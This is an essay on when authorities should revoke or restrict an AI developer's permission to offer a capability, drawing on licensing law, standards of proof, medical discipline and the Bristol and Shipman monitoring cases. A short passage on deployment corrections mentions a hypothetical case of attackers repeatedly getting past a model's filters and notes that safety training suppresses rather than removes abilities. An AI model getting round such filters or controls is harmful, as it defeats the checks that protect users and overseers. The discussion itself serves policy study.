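# When repeated safety failures should cost an AI developer permission to offer a capability

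## Permission, revocation and standards of proof

Governments allow many risky activities only as long as people and companies do them competently. Medical boards can stop a doctor from practising, and bank supervisors can stop a bank from growing. Authorities now face the same problem with developers of artificial intelligence (AI). One function of an AI system, such as driving cars on freeways or altering photographs of people, may keep failing dangerously after several attempts to fix it. An authority then has to decide whether the developer should lose permission to offer that function. A handful of failures may be bad luck, so acting on them could destroy something useful, but waiting for certainty could allow a great deal of harm. Older fields have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

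### Licences and the freedom to sell

A licence is a permission that an authority grants in advance, and acting without it is unlawful. Doctors and banks need one. Most products can be sold without a licence, and an authority that objects has to find a legal power to stop the sale afterwards. AI developers mostly have this freedom. A company can put a chatbot or an image generator on the American market without asking any agency first, although some AI laws give governments more power to intervene, and some bills would do so. Driverless taxis are an exception, since California requires permits for them to carry passengers.

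The burden of proof depends on whether the developer needs a licence. An applicant for a licence generally has to prove eligibility, as USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* notes, so gaps in the evidence count against the applicant. Once the licence is granted, the agency has to prove that it should be revoked. A developer that is free to sell without a licence has the same protection from the start, without having shown that its product is safe, and the authority might not examine the evidence seriously until after the failures.

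### The ladder of measures

Revocation is the top of a ladder, and an authority can usually stop lower down.

| Measure | What changes for the holder | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing yet, but a further failure may cost the permission | Time and a clean record |
| Condition | A new duty, such as monitoring or reporting | A decision to lift it |
| Restriction | Loss of part of the permission; the rest stands | Success in an exit test |
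| Suspension | Loss of the permission for a time | A decision to restore or revoke |
| Revocation | Loss of the permission with no set end | Only a new application or petition |

An exit test is what the holder must show before a restriction or suspension ends. A summary suspension takes effect before any hearing because the authority thinks delay would be dangerous.

In the 1970s Illinois set nearly all its penalties for bad drivers by formula, and the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed those rules in *Dixon v. Love* (1977). For a driver with three moving offences in twelve months, the penalty depended on points: 20 to 44 points meant a suspension of up to two months, 100 to 109 points a suspension of up to twelve months, and more than 110 points revocation for at least a year. A third suspension within ten years meant revocation regardless of points. Love, a Chicago truck driver, had already had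 his licence suspended twice when the state warned him in March 1975 that he would lose it if he was convicted of speeding again. He was convicted four days later, and the state revoked his licence in June. He then got a restricted permit on grounds of hardship.

Permission for AI naturally applies to a capability, meaning one thing that a developer offers a system to do, such as freeway driving, rather than to the whole product or the company. US law allows permissions that narrow. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, defines a "license" to include all or part of a permission, and licensing to include limiting a license or setting conditions on it.

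It was already fairly clear in 2023 that a developer can technically withdraw one part of a system. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer can do with a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers. The developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove a feature, filter the outputs, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down, if necessary until an independent reviewer approves its return. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), presents these measures as a spectrum from which developers can combine several.

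Two hypothetical incidents in the 2023 report illustrate that restricting part of a model's use works only if the failure is confined to that part. In one, a company finds that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign. It restores an old cap on requests for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and lifts the cap some months later, after identifying the culprits. In the other, attackers keep getting past a model's filters. The company considers keeping the approved customers connected, but withdraws the model entirely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

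These measures also have technical limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying ability, so an authority that orders a capability's removal still has to check that it does not return. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can enforce most of these measures on the copies. Fully shutting down a model that other services depend on can break those services, which in some industries could lead to deaths. By contrast, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had built on them.

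### Burden and standard of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. Under the preponderance of the evidence standard, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. The clear and convincing evidence standard requires the claim to be highly probable. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is the highest of the three standards.

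In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man indefinitely to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error. Preponderance of the evidence splits that risk roughly equally between the two sides, while the criminal standard puts almost all of it on society. The Court chose the middle standard for commitment, partly because a factfinder might otherwise commit someone over "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". Revoking an AI developer's permission over a few bad incidents raises a very similar worry. The Court acknowledged that no direct studies showed how jurors understand the three standards, so the choice of standard may change fewer outcomes than lawyers suppose.

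Preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in American civil cases, as a unanimous Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). A higher standard applies if a statute or the Constitution requires one, or in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship. Stopping a company from offering one function of one product does not much resemble taking away a person's citizenship, so the exception for coercive action probably would not apply.

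The leading case for federal agencies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, found by a preponderance of the evidence that Steadman, a mutual fund manager, had broken antifraud and other rules. It permanently barred him from working with investment advisers or registered investment companies. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence, but the Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the side that proposes an order carries the burden of proof, and a sanction must be "in accordance with" substantial evidence. Relying on that wording and a House committee report, the Court concluded that Congress had chosen the preponderance standard.

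The ruling is narrow. The Court was interpreting a statute and declined to judge whether Congress had chosen wisely, and Steadman had made no constitutional argument. Justice Powell objected in dissent that fraud traditionally required clear and convincing proof, and that permanently losing a profession is worse than many criminal fines. His objection has less force for a large company with many products, but a small developer with a single product is closer to Steadman's position. The appeals court had also sent the case back for the SEC to explain "why lesser sanctions will not suffice". An agency may therefore prove violations on the balance of evidence and still have to explain why it went straight to the harshest sanction.

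The authority must establish that the failures happened and that they form a pattern, meaning a set of failures that a rule or decision-maker treats as showing incapacity rather than isolated error. The Court made a similar distinction in *Addington* between whether a person did certain things, which is a straightforward factual question, and whether the person is dangerous, which depends on how experts interpret the facts. Statistical tests can help with part of the judgment about a pattern by estimating how many failures chance alone would produce.

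### Notice, hearings and review

Federal law normally gives a licence holder a chance to correct violations before losing the licence. Under section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency may suspend or revoke a licence only if, before starting proceedings, it has given the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". The agency need not do so if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

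The safety exception is wide enough to cover nearly any case about a dangerous AI function, so the second chance is rather fragile. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, the rule that the US firearms and explosives bureau applies to explosives licences, sensibly gives the holder 15 days to respond to a notice and requires an official who wants to rely on an exception to allege it in the revocation notice. A developer with no licence is worse off, because the wording of section 558(c) protects only licences, which an agency grants, and not a general freedom to sell.

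The Constitution adds a more flexible protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before a full evidentiary hearing, so long as he could have one later. To decide how much procedure is due, and when, a court weighs three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
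- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

The Court applied these factors to Love's driving licence in 1977 and upheld revocation without a prior hearing. The licence mattered to him, though less than subsistence payments would. The public had a strong interest in getting hazardous drivers off the road quickly. The risk of error was small, because Love had already had the chance of a full court hearing on each of his speeding charges. Reports of AI failures have seldom been tested in court, so an authority that acts on them without a prior hearing takes a larger risk of error than Illinois did.

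Under *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a U.S. state can impose a short suspension on little proof, but a prompt hearing must follow. New York had suspended a harness-horse trainer for 15 days after a urine test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court held that an interim suspension required only probable cause, which an expert's statement about the test result could establish without cross-examination. But the state had set no deadline for the hearing, and its racing board could take another 30 days to decide afterwards. The Court found the suspension unconstitutional because the trainer could easily have served the whole penalty before anyone tested the evidence.

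Finally, a holder can challenge the agency's decision in court. Federal judges set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious, or that lack substantial evidence in the hearing record. They check only whether a reasonable mind could have accepted the evidence as adequate, and they do not reweigh it, as the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Steadman*. Most of the protection against a bad decision therefore has to come from the agency's own procedure.

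### How sure an authority should be

The law sets minimum standards. How sure an authority ought to be depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and a short calculation makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that the developer is incapable of offering the capability safely. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful revocation, which falls on users as well as on the developer, and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the authority revokes, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it leaves the permission alone, the expected cost is *pM*. Revocation is the cheaper course when

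*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If a wrongful revocation is three times as harmful as a missed one (*W* = 3*M*), the threshold is 0.75. Courts attach no number to clear and convincing evidence, but 0.75 is roughly right. If a missed revocation is three times as harmful as a wrongful one, the threshold is 0.25, and the authority should revoke above that threshold even if the developer is probably competent. No ordinary standard of proof permits that while the authority has to prove incapacity, so a legislature that wanted this result would have to put the burden of proof on the developer.

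Judge Posner set out an equivalent formula for preliminary injunctions, which are temporary court orders, in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), where a distributor had won an injunction against the supplier that dropped it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" and reported the criticism that it virtually abolished judges' customary discretion. A more basic difficulty for AI is that *W* and *M* are usually guesses, and an official can pick guesses to suit a conclusion already reached. The formula is still useful because officials who use it must state which mistake they fear more, and by roughly how much.

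It also explains why a suspension can rest on weaker proof. Suppose that an incapable developer would cause one unit of harm a month for 24 months, so that *M* is 24. A wrongful revocation would do half a unit of damage a month through lost service, 12 in all, plus 60 units of lasting damage because customers leave and engineers take other jobs. *W* is then 72 and the threshold is 72/96, or 0.75. A one-month suspension risks half a unit of lost service to prevent one unit of harm, so its threshold is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The suspension's threshold is lower because its effects are reversible, not because it is shorter. Without the 60 units of lasting damage, revocation would have a threshold of 12/36, also about 0.33. A suspension that lasts until the customers have left is in effect a revocation, imposed with less than half the certainty that a revocation needs. The prompt hearing that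 the Court required for Barchi guards against this.

Milder measures can also raise the threshold for revocation. Suppose *W* and *M* are both 100, which gives a threshold of 0.5, but a restriction with almost no downside would prevent 80 of the 100 units of harm. Revocation would then prevent only 20 more, so its threshold would rise to 100/120, or about 0.83. The same reasoning underlies the demand that the SEC explain why a milder sanction would not be enough.

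### Paralysis and arbitrariness

An authority can fail in two further ways, whatever threshold it picks. It can be paralysed, meaning that it does not act on a pattern of failures it already knows about. It can also be arbitrary, meaning that it acts without a stated test or treats similar cases differently. An authority that has not yet heard of the failures is not paralysed, and one that publishes a sensible test and applies it evenly can still make the wrong decision about a particular developer without being arbitrary.

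An agency faces more legal risk from treating a developer arbitrarily than from failing to act. A developer treated arbitrarily can sue and has strong reason to. The public can in principle sue over a failure to act, which the United States Code counts as "agency action", but US courts have long been reluctant to order an agency to begin enforcement. An official who fears a lawsuit therefore has more reason to delay than to act.

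Fixed rules are one answer to both problems. In *Dixon v. Love* the U.S. Supreme Court praised Illinois for replacing a vague question about a driver's "disrespect" for the law with a count of offences, because drivers then knew when they would lose their licences and the state treated similar drivers alike. The rule also left officials no choice about the third suspension. But a simple count ignores exposure, the number of uses, miles or patients in which a failure could have occurred. A truck driver covers far more miles than most people and so has more chances to get a ticket. Illinois partly allowed for this by letting a suspended commercial driver keep driving for work unless he had committed five offences, at least two of them on the job. A count of failures for an AI system with hundreds of millions of users needs some similar allowance, or the most widely used system will tend to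 look like the most dangerous one.

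## Medical boards: negligent acts in California and Florida and the fair sample in Britain

Medical regulators face the same difficulty with counting failures that Illinois had with its drivers, and they have handled it in different ways. California can discipline a doctor for two negligent acts. Under Florida's constitution, a doctor loses their licence after three incidents of malpractice. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which registers the country's doctors, can act against a doctor whose work is poor overall, and it normally proves this by reviewing a sample of that work. Only the British method takes much account of how many patients the doctor treated without trouble.

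### Two negligent acts in California

*Section 2234* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023) requires the state's medical board to act against a doctor charged with unprofessional conduct. The term covers gross negligence, incompetence and "repeated negligent acts" (two or more). An act is negligent if it departs from the standard of care, roughly the care that doctors ordinarily give in similar circumstances. A single negligent act is therefore enough only if it is grossly negligent. The section does not define gross negligence. Missouri has a similar list of grounds, and the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Bever v. State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts* (2001) explains that courts there take the phrase to mean conscious indifference to a professional duty. A surgeon who left halfway through an operation would probably meet that definition.

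It can be hard to tell whether a doctor has committed one negligent act or two, because one wrong decision often leads to others. A doctor who makes the wrong diagnosis will usually go on to give the wrong treatment. California counts the two together as one negligent act if the treatment would have suited the condition diagnosed. But if the standard of care later calls for a new diagnosis or a different treatment, and the doctor falls short again, California counts that as a separate breach.

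Suppose a man sees a doctor about a swollen, painful calf after a long flight. The doctor negligently fails to consider a blood clot, diagnoses a pulled muscle, and recommends rest and painkillers. This is one negligent act, because the treatment is reasonable for a pulled muscle. Three days later, the man comes back short of breath. A competent doctor would reconsider the diagnosis, since a clot can travel to the lungs. If the doctor sticks to the pulled muscle and renews the prescription, that is a second negligent act. The number of negligent acts doesn't depend on whether the man recovers or dies.

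Florida would count only one incident in either version, because the Florida Statutes' *Repeated medical malpractice* (2017) groups together all malpractice from a series of wrongful acts in treating one patient.

| What the doctor does | Negligent acts in California | Incidents in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the clot and treats a pulled muscle | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same, and keeps to the diagnosis when the man returns short of breath | 2 | 1 |
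| Misses a clot in each of two patients | 2 | 2 |

California's approach carries over to AI fairly well. One flawed version of an image generator might produce thousands of unlawful pictures in a day, all because of one bad decision to release it. If complaints then make the flaw obvious and the developer leaves the same version running, that is a second bad decision. An authority that counted decisions would not treat a single flaw in a popular product as thousands of failures. It would also need some equivalent of gross negligence, because one bad decision about a system with many millions of users can do far more harm than two bad decisions by a doctor.

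### Clear and convincing evidence

California's board has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, the middle of the three standards of proof. The California Court of Appeal set this rule in *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1982). The board had accused Marvin Ettinger of incompetence and gross negligence in treating one patient, and later added allegations about four others. It found nothing against him on those four, but it ordered a one-year suspension over the first patient, put the suspension on hold, and placed him on probation for a year. Its hearing panel had rejected the higher standard and decided the case on a preponderance of the evidence. The court ordered the board to reinstate his certificate until it had decided the case again.

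The court had two main reasons. California already required the higher standard for disciplining lawyers and estate agents, and the court thought it anomalous to give doctors less protection. It also distinguished doctors from state employees, whom the state could dismiss on a preponderance of the evidence, because a dismissed employee loses a job with one employer while a doctor without a licence cannot practise for anyone.

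The first reason is only an appeal to consistency. The second is better, but like Justice Powell's objection in *Steadman*, it is weaker when applied to a large AI developer. The court also did not discuss how many patients might be harmed if a higher standard kept bad doctors in practice, even though it described the purpose of discipline as protecting the public.

American states still disagree about the standard of proof in medical discipline. In *Nguyen v. State, Department of Health Medical Quality Assurance Commission*, a Washington court held that the federal Constitution requires clear and convincing evidence. The Wisconsin Attorney General concluded the opposite in *75 Op. Att'y Gen. 76* (1986), relying on a New Jersey case about a doctor named Polk. Missouri's board also needs only a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in *Steadman*.

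In Florida, suspending or revoking a doctor's licence requires clear and convincing evidence, while anything milder requires only the greater weight of the evidence, according to the Florida Senate staff analysis *Repeated Medical Malpractice* (2005). Applicants for a licence also have to meet only the lower standard of proof. This seems the most sensible of the arrangements, since a wrongful fine does much less harm than a wrongful revocation.

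### The expert's standard of care

A board also needs evidence of what a competent doctor would have done, which usually requires an expert witness. Missouri's board lost much of its case against Grant Bever because its expert left something out.

Bever was an obstetrician in the Kansas City area. Two hospitals had already suspended his privileges (his permission to treat patients there) when the board complained to the state's hearing commission about his care of three women. The commission found negligence in all three cases, and the board revoked his licence. The board's expert, an assistant professor of obstetrics, had testified that Bever fell below the "standard of care" without defining the term. In Missouri law it means the skill and learning that members of the profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The Missouri Court of Appeals held that an expert who does not say they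 are using this definition may be applying personal views about good practice, which could be much stricter.

The court set aside several findings of negligence for this reason. One concerned a woman whom Bever sent home while she was having contractions every four minutes. Her son was born two days later, at 29 weeks, and died after six days. The court found that the board had not proved Bever's treatment of her improper, without deciding that it was proper.

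Two findings survived, largely because Bever had supplied the missing evidence himself under cross-examination. He agreed that certain guidelines for confirming foetal age were the standard of care before an elective caesarean, and the board's expert had testified that Bever departed from them. He also accepted that another patient, who was bleeding heavily after giving birth, needed either prompt surgery or a transfer. She did not reach a larger hospital for nearly eight hours, and she received 39 units of blood there.

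Those two findings were enough for "repeated negligence", which Missouri defines much as California does, but not for incompetence. The court took incompetence to mean a general lack of professional ability, or of the disposition to use it, and two negligent acts of different kinds did not show that. It contrasted a Maine case in which a court had found a dentist incompetent after what it called a pattern of negligence with five patients. Because some of the grounds for discipline no longer stood, the board had to reconsider the penalty.

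An expert who called an AI system "unsafe" would be open to the same objection as Bever's critic. The problem would probably be worse, because AI developers have had little time to establish an ordinary practice that an expert could describe. An authority could avoid most of this problem by publishing in advance the error rate or safeguards it expects. It would also have to choose between Missouri's two ideas, incompetence and repeated negligence. Incompetence is closer to what an authority wants to know, which is whether the developer can offer the capability safely, but repeated negligence is much easier to prove.

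### Suspension, probation and reinstatement

Disciplinary cases take a long time, so boards can act before a case ends. A Florida agency can suspend or restrict a licence at once if it finds an immediate serious danger to the public. It must give specific facts and reasons in writing, do no more than the emergency requires, and promptly begin ordinary proceedings. A court can review its findings.

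An interim order can still last a long time. In April 2007 a GMC panel imposed conditions on an anaesthetist for 18 months while his case was pending, according to the High Court's judgment in *Ali, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council*. In January 2008 it decided to suspend him for the rest of that period. An AI authority with a similar power would need a shorter limit or a faster hearing, because a suspension that long could amount to a revocation.

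Boards often use probation in place of suspension or revocation. The terms can be quite specific, as in the Missouri Court of Appeals case *Albanna v. State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts* (2008). Faisal Albanna was a neurosurgeon who often took on patients whom other surgeons had turned away. The board complained about his care of six patients, and the hearing commission found violations with two. The board put him on probation for five years. Before certain kinds of surgery, his patients had to complete a fuller consent form and get a second opinion from another neurosurgeon. An authority could similarly restrict one risky function of an AI system and require an outside check on its use.

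In October 2008, the courts were still hearing the dispute over Albanna's probation, more than ten years after he performed the two operations in November 1996 and June 1998. A judge had stayed the discipline during the appeal. The board had investigated and reached a decision, but its decision did not protect patients while the stay lasted.

Probation can also be followed by more serious accusations. Washington's board suspended Bang Nguyen's licence in 1989 because his practice had fallen below acceptable standards, then stayed the suspension on conditions. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the state later accused him of poor care of 22 patients and sexual misconduct with three. The state commission found the sexual misconduct proved, revoked his licence indefinitely and barred him from seeking a new one for five years. A court then reversed the decision over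 the standard of proof.

One case is weak evidence of how often probation fails, but it raises the question of what a board should have to prove the second time. Nossaman's *Court of Appeal Chips Away at Constitutional Rights of Professional Licensees*, a law firm's commentary, complains that a California court has set a lower burden of proof for revoking the licence of someone already on probation. The lower burden seems fair enough as long as the board proved the original failures to the full standard, because the board has already shown that the doctor was at fault and the doctor knows the conditions of probation.

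A doctor who has lost a licence may be able to petition for its return. In May 2026, the Medical Board of California (2026) discussed whether its decision on one such petition, from John Edward Massey, should become a precedent for later cases. Such precedents would make decisions less arbitrary, because petitioners could see what had satisfied the board before.

British panels ask about repair earlier, before they impose any penalty. They decide first whether the doctor failed and then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. In *Cohen v General Medical Council* (2008), a High Court judge criticised a panel for not properly considering whether the fault was easy to remedy. A panel can find that a doctor's performance was deficient but that the doctor is fit to practise, as happened in the case that the law firm Richard Nelson LLP records in *gmc v dr rahim*. An AI developer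 would nearly always argue that its fault was easy to remedy, since it can retrain a model or add a filter within days. An authority that adopted the British approach would have to test the repair before giving credit for it.

### Three incidents in Florida

In 2004, 71% of Florida's voters approved a constitutional amendment that bars anyone "found to have committed three or more incidents of medical malpractice" from holding a licence as a medical doctor in the state, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida Medical Malpractice Protection, Amendment 8 (2004)*. The medical board cannot make exceptions. The finding can come from a court's final judgment, a final decision of the board or binding arbitration.

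The legislature put the amendment into effect with a 2005 statute that made three incidents much harder to reach. Patients who sue for malpractice need only a preponderance of the evidence to win. Under the statute, the board must read the record of each such case and decide whether the evidence would also support the finding under the clear and convincing standard. Only findings that pass this review count towards the three. If a doctor has lost three lawsuits and one verdict fails the review, the doctor has two incidents and keeps the licence, unless the board has another ground for revoking it. If each verdict independently had a 60% chance of passing, all three would pass about 22% of the time.

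American Medical News (2005) noted that settlements do not count. Florida's earlier disciplinary rule included them, treating a doctor as having committed repeated malpractice after three negligence claims within five years that each led to a payment of more than $50,000. The board could choose whether to act on that rule, whereas the new one is mandatory. But the 2005 statute applied its narrower definition to ordinary discipline too, so settlements stopped counting there as well, even though voters had asked for a tougher rule.

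Gentry (2009), in *‘3 strikes’ toll to date?*, reported from health department figures that no doctor had lost a licence under the three-incident rule by September 2009. Over the same four years, the state's two boards of medicine had revoked 64 licences on other grounds or accepted their permanent surrender. Few doctors would have had time to collect three findings by then, because only incidents after 2 November 2004 count and a malpractice suit can take years. Gentry also notes that the department did not make clear whether the boards had rejected any cases or had never received one.

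Scott McMillen, a lawyer for injured patients, blamed the statute. Sorrel (2009), in *Florida lawsuit takes swing at 3-strikes liability rule*, describes a suit he brought for the parents of a six-year-old boy who had lost a foot. The parents asked the court to count any verdict against the doctor as a strike and to declare the statute unconstitutional. McMillen argued that no patient would volunteer to prove a case to the higher standard, so nearly every verdict would need the board's approval, even though voters had wanted verdicts to count without it. The Florida Medical Association's lawyer, Jeffery Scott, replied that emotion easily sways juries and that the medical board should decide whether a doctor loses a licence.

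A verdict reached on a preponderance of the evidence is weak support for ending a doctor's career, and the board's review corrects for that. But the amendment was meant to work without the board's judgment, and the review put that judgment back. Scott also told Sorrel that doctors were settling cases they would otherwise have fought because they feared a strike. McMillen doubted that this would happen before a doctor faced a third judgment, but even if that is right, a doctor with two strikes can avoid the third by settling. If a rule for AI developers counted only court findings, developers could avoid it the same way, and large ones can afford to settle a great many claims.

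### The fair sample in Britain

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) can act against a doctor for "deficient professional performance" without proving any particular number of negligent acts. The leading case is *Calhaem v General Medical Council* (2007), and *Corbally* (2015), an Irish Medical Organisation conference paper, sets out the judge's principles. Deficient performance is distinct from negligence and misconduct. It means an unacceptably low standard of work, which the GMC must show "by reference to a fair sample of the doctor's work" except in exceptional circumstances. A single negligent treatment is unlikely to be enough unless it is very serious indeed.

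The GMC needs to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, the British name for the preponderance standard, as the High Court confirmed in *The Queen on the application of Wilson v General Medical Council* (2005). In an appeal by a Dr Gupta, the High Court recorded that GMC assessors define unacceptable performance as "repeated or persistent failure".

A sample lets a regulator calculate a failure rate, not just count failures. In a 1960 case about a dentist, British judges held that careless mistakes in two or three cases out of 424 patients did not amount to infamous or disgraceful conduct. Two negligent acts among 424 patients is a rate of about 0.5%, yet two are enough for repeated negligence in California. The British case does not show what counts as deficient performance, because the older charge the judges considered required something close to dishonesty.

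The High Court's *Goodchild-Simpson v General Medical Council* (2014) describes in unusual detail how a sample works in practice. In 2011 the GMC received complaints about the doctor's prescribing, clinical skills and communication, and that November it invited him to be assessed. A team of medical and lay assessors reviewed 50 of his patient records, interviewed colleagues, discussed cases with him and tested him on practical tasks. He passed the knowledge test, but the assessors rated his work unacceptable in assessing patients, treating them, communicating with them and keeping records. A disciplinary panel accepted the report and identified 20 instances of unacceptable assessment in the 50 cases and 11 of unacceptable treatment. In August 2013 it suspended him for nine months, partly because of ill health.

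His lawyer challenged the sample. GMC assessors normally take 25 records from each of two posts, but all 50 in this case came from one emergency department, where he had worked as a temporary doctor for less than three weeks. Some dated from a busy bank holiday. The assessors had tried another hospital, which could find only one record of a patient he had treated. The judge held that a sample has to be relevant and the best available, not perfect, and that assessors should allow for its weaknesses when they draw conclusions. The samples were also only part of the evidence.

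The judge was probably right on the law, but the lawyer's complaint had some statistical merit. If the 20 bad assessments came from 20 different records out of 50, the failure rate was 40%. If those 50 records had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 26% to 55%, which would still be alarming. But they came from one short posting, so they were not a random sample of the doctor's career, and checking more records from the same few days would not have fixed that. The lawyer also objected that nobody had compared the doctor with colleagues of his grade in the same department. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 40% was due to the doctor and how much to a disorganised hospital.

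In *Dr Manjula Krippendorf v The General Medical Council* (2000), the Privy Council held that a committee should look at a doctor's actual record, not at hypothetical performance in hypothetical cases. The GMC's rules changed afterwards, and the later assessment of Goodchild-Simpson used both records and tests. The same choice between records and tests arises with AI, where developers often offer benchmark scores as evidence of safety. Records of real use are better evidence of what happens to users, though tests can cover dangerous situations that rarely come up.

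Sampling should be much easier for AI than for medicine, since developers can log what their systems do. But small samples will usually miss rare disasters. If a system fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses, a random sample of 50 will contain no failure about 99.5% of the time. An authority would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing even one. It has to rely on incident reports for failures that are rare and terrible, which is presumably why *Calhaem* allows for a single very serious case.

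Ireland's Supreme Court rejected the fair sample for much this reason. Martin Corbally, a children's surgeon in Dublin, had used one wrong word in his notes about a fold of tissue under a toddler's upper lip. After several more mix-ups, not all of them his fault, a colleague operated on the fold under her tongue instead. The child had the correct operation the same day and recovered. A committee of Ireland's Medical Council made three findings of poor performance from this one episode, and the Council admonished Corbally. In the Irish High Court's *Corbally -v- Medical Council & ors* (2013), the judge followed *Calhaem* and held that a single lapse must be serious to justify a sanction. In the Supreme Court, however, Mr Justice McKechnie thought that requiring a fair sample would seriously jeopardise the Council's duty to protect the public, according to The Irish Times' *Corbally ruling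 raises big questions on regulation*.

Sampling a doctor's work is also slow. Goodchild-Simpson was suspended 21 months after the GMC invited him to be assessed. A regulator that uses this method needs a way to decide which doctors warrant an assessment, and interim powers for the most dangerous ones.

### Doctors with many paid claims

Malpractice payments are an obvious way to choose. A 2016 study by David Studdert and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 American doctors between 2005 and 2014, using the federal data bank to which insurers report payments. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims. Past claims also predicted future ones. Doctors with three paid claims had a 24% chance of another within two years. After adjustment for specialty and other differences, their risk of another paid claim was about three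 times that of doctors with one.

Most such doctors seem to carry on working. In 2019 Studdert and colleagues published a study of 480,894 doctors in the same journal. Those with five or more paid claims had 45% higher odds of giving up practice than doctors with none, but they also had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where fewer colleagues would notice mistakes. They were no more likely to move to a different area. Neither study measured what medical boards did, so the results fit with weak enforcement but do not prove it. Some boards may have investigated these doctors and found them competent.

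The American Medical Association has long argued that liability data are a poor test of a doctor's quality, as Sorrel notes. The argument is reasonable, since insurers settle some claims because a trial would cost more, and many injured patients never sue. Claims also depend on the kind of work. In the 2016 study, neurosurgeons were about four times as likely as psychiatrists to have a further paid claim. A surgeon like Albanna, who accepts patients others refuse, might accumulate claims without being any worse than his colleagues.

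These objections are strong against revoking a licence because of paid claims, but much weaker against using claims to decide whose work to inspect. On Studdert's figures, about three-quarters of the doctors with three paid claims had no further one in the next two years. Revoking all their licences would remove many doctors who were not about to have another paid claim. Reviewing 50 records from each of them would burden the competent ones very little. Florida's data would support such screening, since insurers and others made payments on 1,223 malpractice claims there in 2025, according to Indigo's *Florida Malpractice Claims, Defending Yourself in the Sunshine State*, an insurer's guide. The three-incident rule does not count any of those payments that came from settlements.

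## Bristol and Shipman: a statistical test for a pattern of failures

An authority that uses past failures to choose whom to inspect has to judge, each time a new failure occurs, whether there have been too many. Two British medical scandals led statisticians to work on this problem. In both, patients died in unusually high numbers for years before anyone stopped it.

### Deaths at Bristol and in Shipman's practice

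Bristol Royal Infirmary was a specialist centre for heart surgery on children. From 1991 to 1995, between 30 and 35 more babies died there after open-heart surgery than a typical English unit would have lost, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*. People first raised concerns about the service in 1986 or 1987, and some inside the hospital did so from 1988. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and then collected figures, which he showed to more and more colleagues. None of them told him he was wrong, but they told him to check his information and discuss it with the people it concerned. By then the surgical team's own figures also showed poor results, but an unusually good 1990 had reassured the team. The hospital formally stopped the surgery only in 1995.

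The inquiry described Bristol as "awash with data", but nobody had the job of acting on the data. The advisory group for specialist centres thought that the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were monitoring quality, while the College thought that the advisory group or the hospital was. One member and one official of the advisory group had evidence of the high death rate by 1992 but did not share it with the rest of the group.

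Harold Shipman's case was different because, for most of it, no authority knew there was a pattern. Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, killed about 250 patients between 1971 and 1998, according to the final estimate recorded by The National Archives. He usually injected them with diamorphine, the medical form of heroin, and altered their notes to make the deaths look natural. The Shipman Inquiry found that death registration, cremation certificates and coroners' investigations had all failed to detect him. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at the practice opposite, told the coroner how many of Shipman's patients were dying. The first police investigation did not stop him, and a second began that July, after he had forged a victim's will.

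### When an alarm would have sounded

David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who gave evidence to both inquiries, studied with colleagues whether routine monitoring would have caught these failures sooner. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied one test to three sets of old records: Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997, babies who had heart surgery at Bristol from 1984 to 1995, and adults treated by a team of heart surgeons in London. The test compares the number of deaths with the number expected for such patients and adds up the evidence as it arrives.

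At Bristol the test could have raised an alarm once the national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out, several years before the surgery stopped. The London surgeons never triggered an alarm. For Shipman the alarm came in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. An alarm in 1997 would have come only about a year before his arrest.

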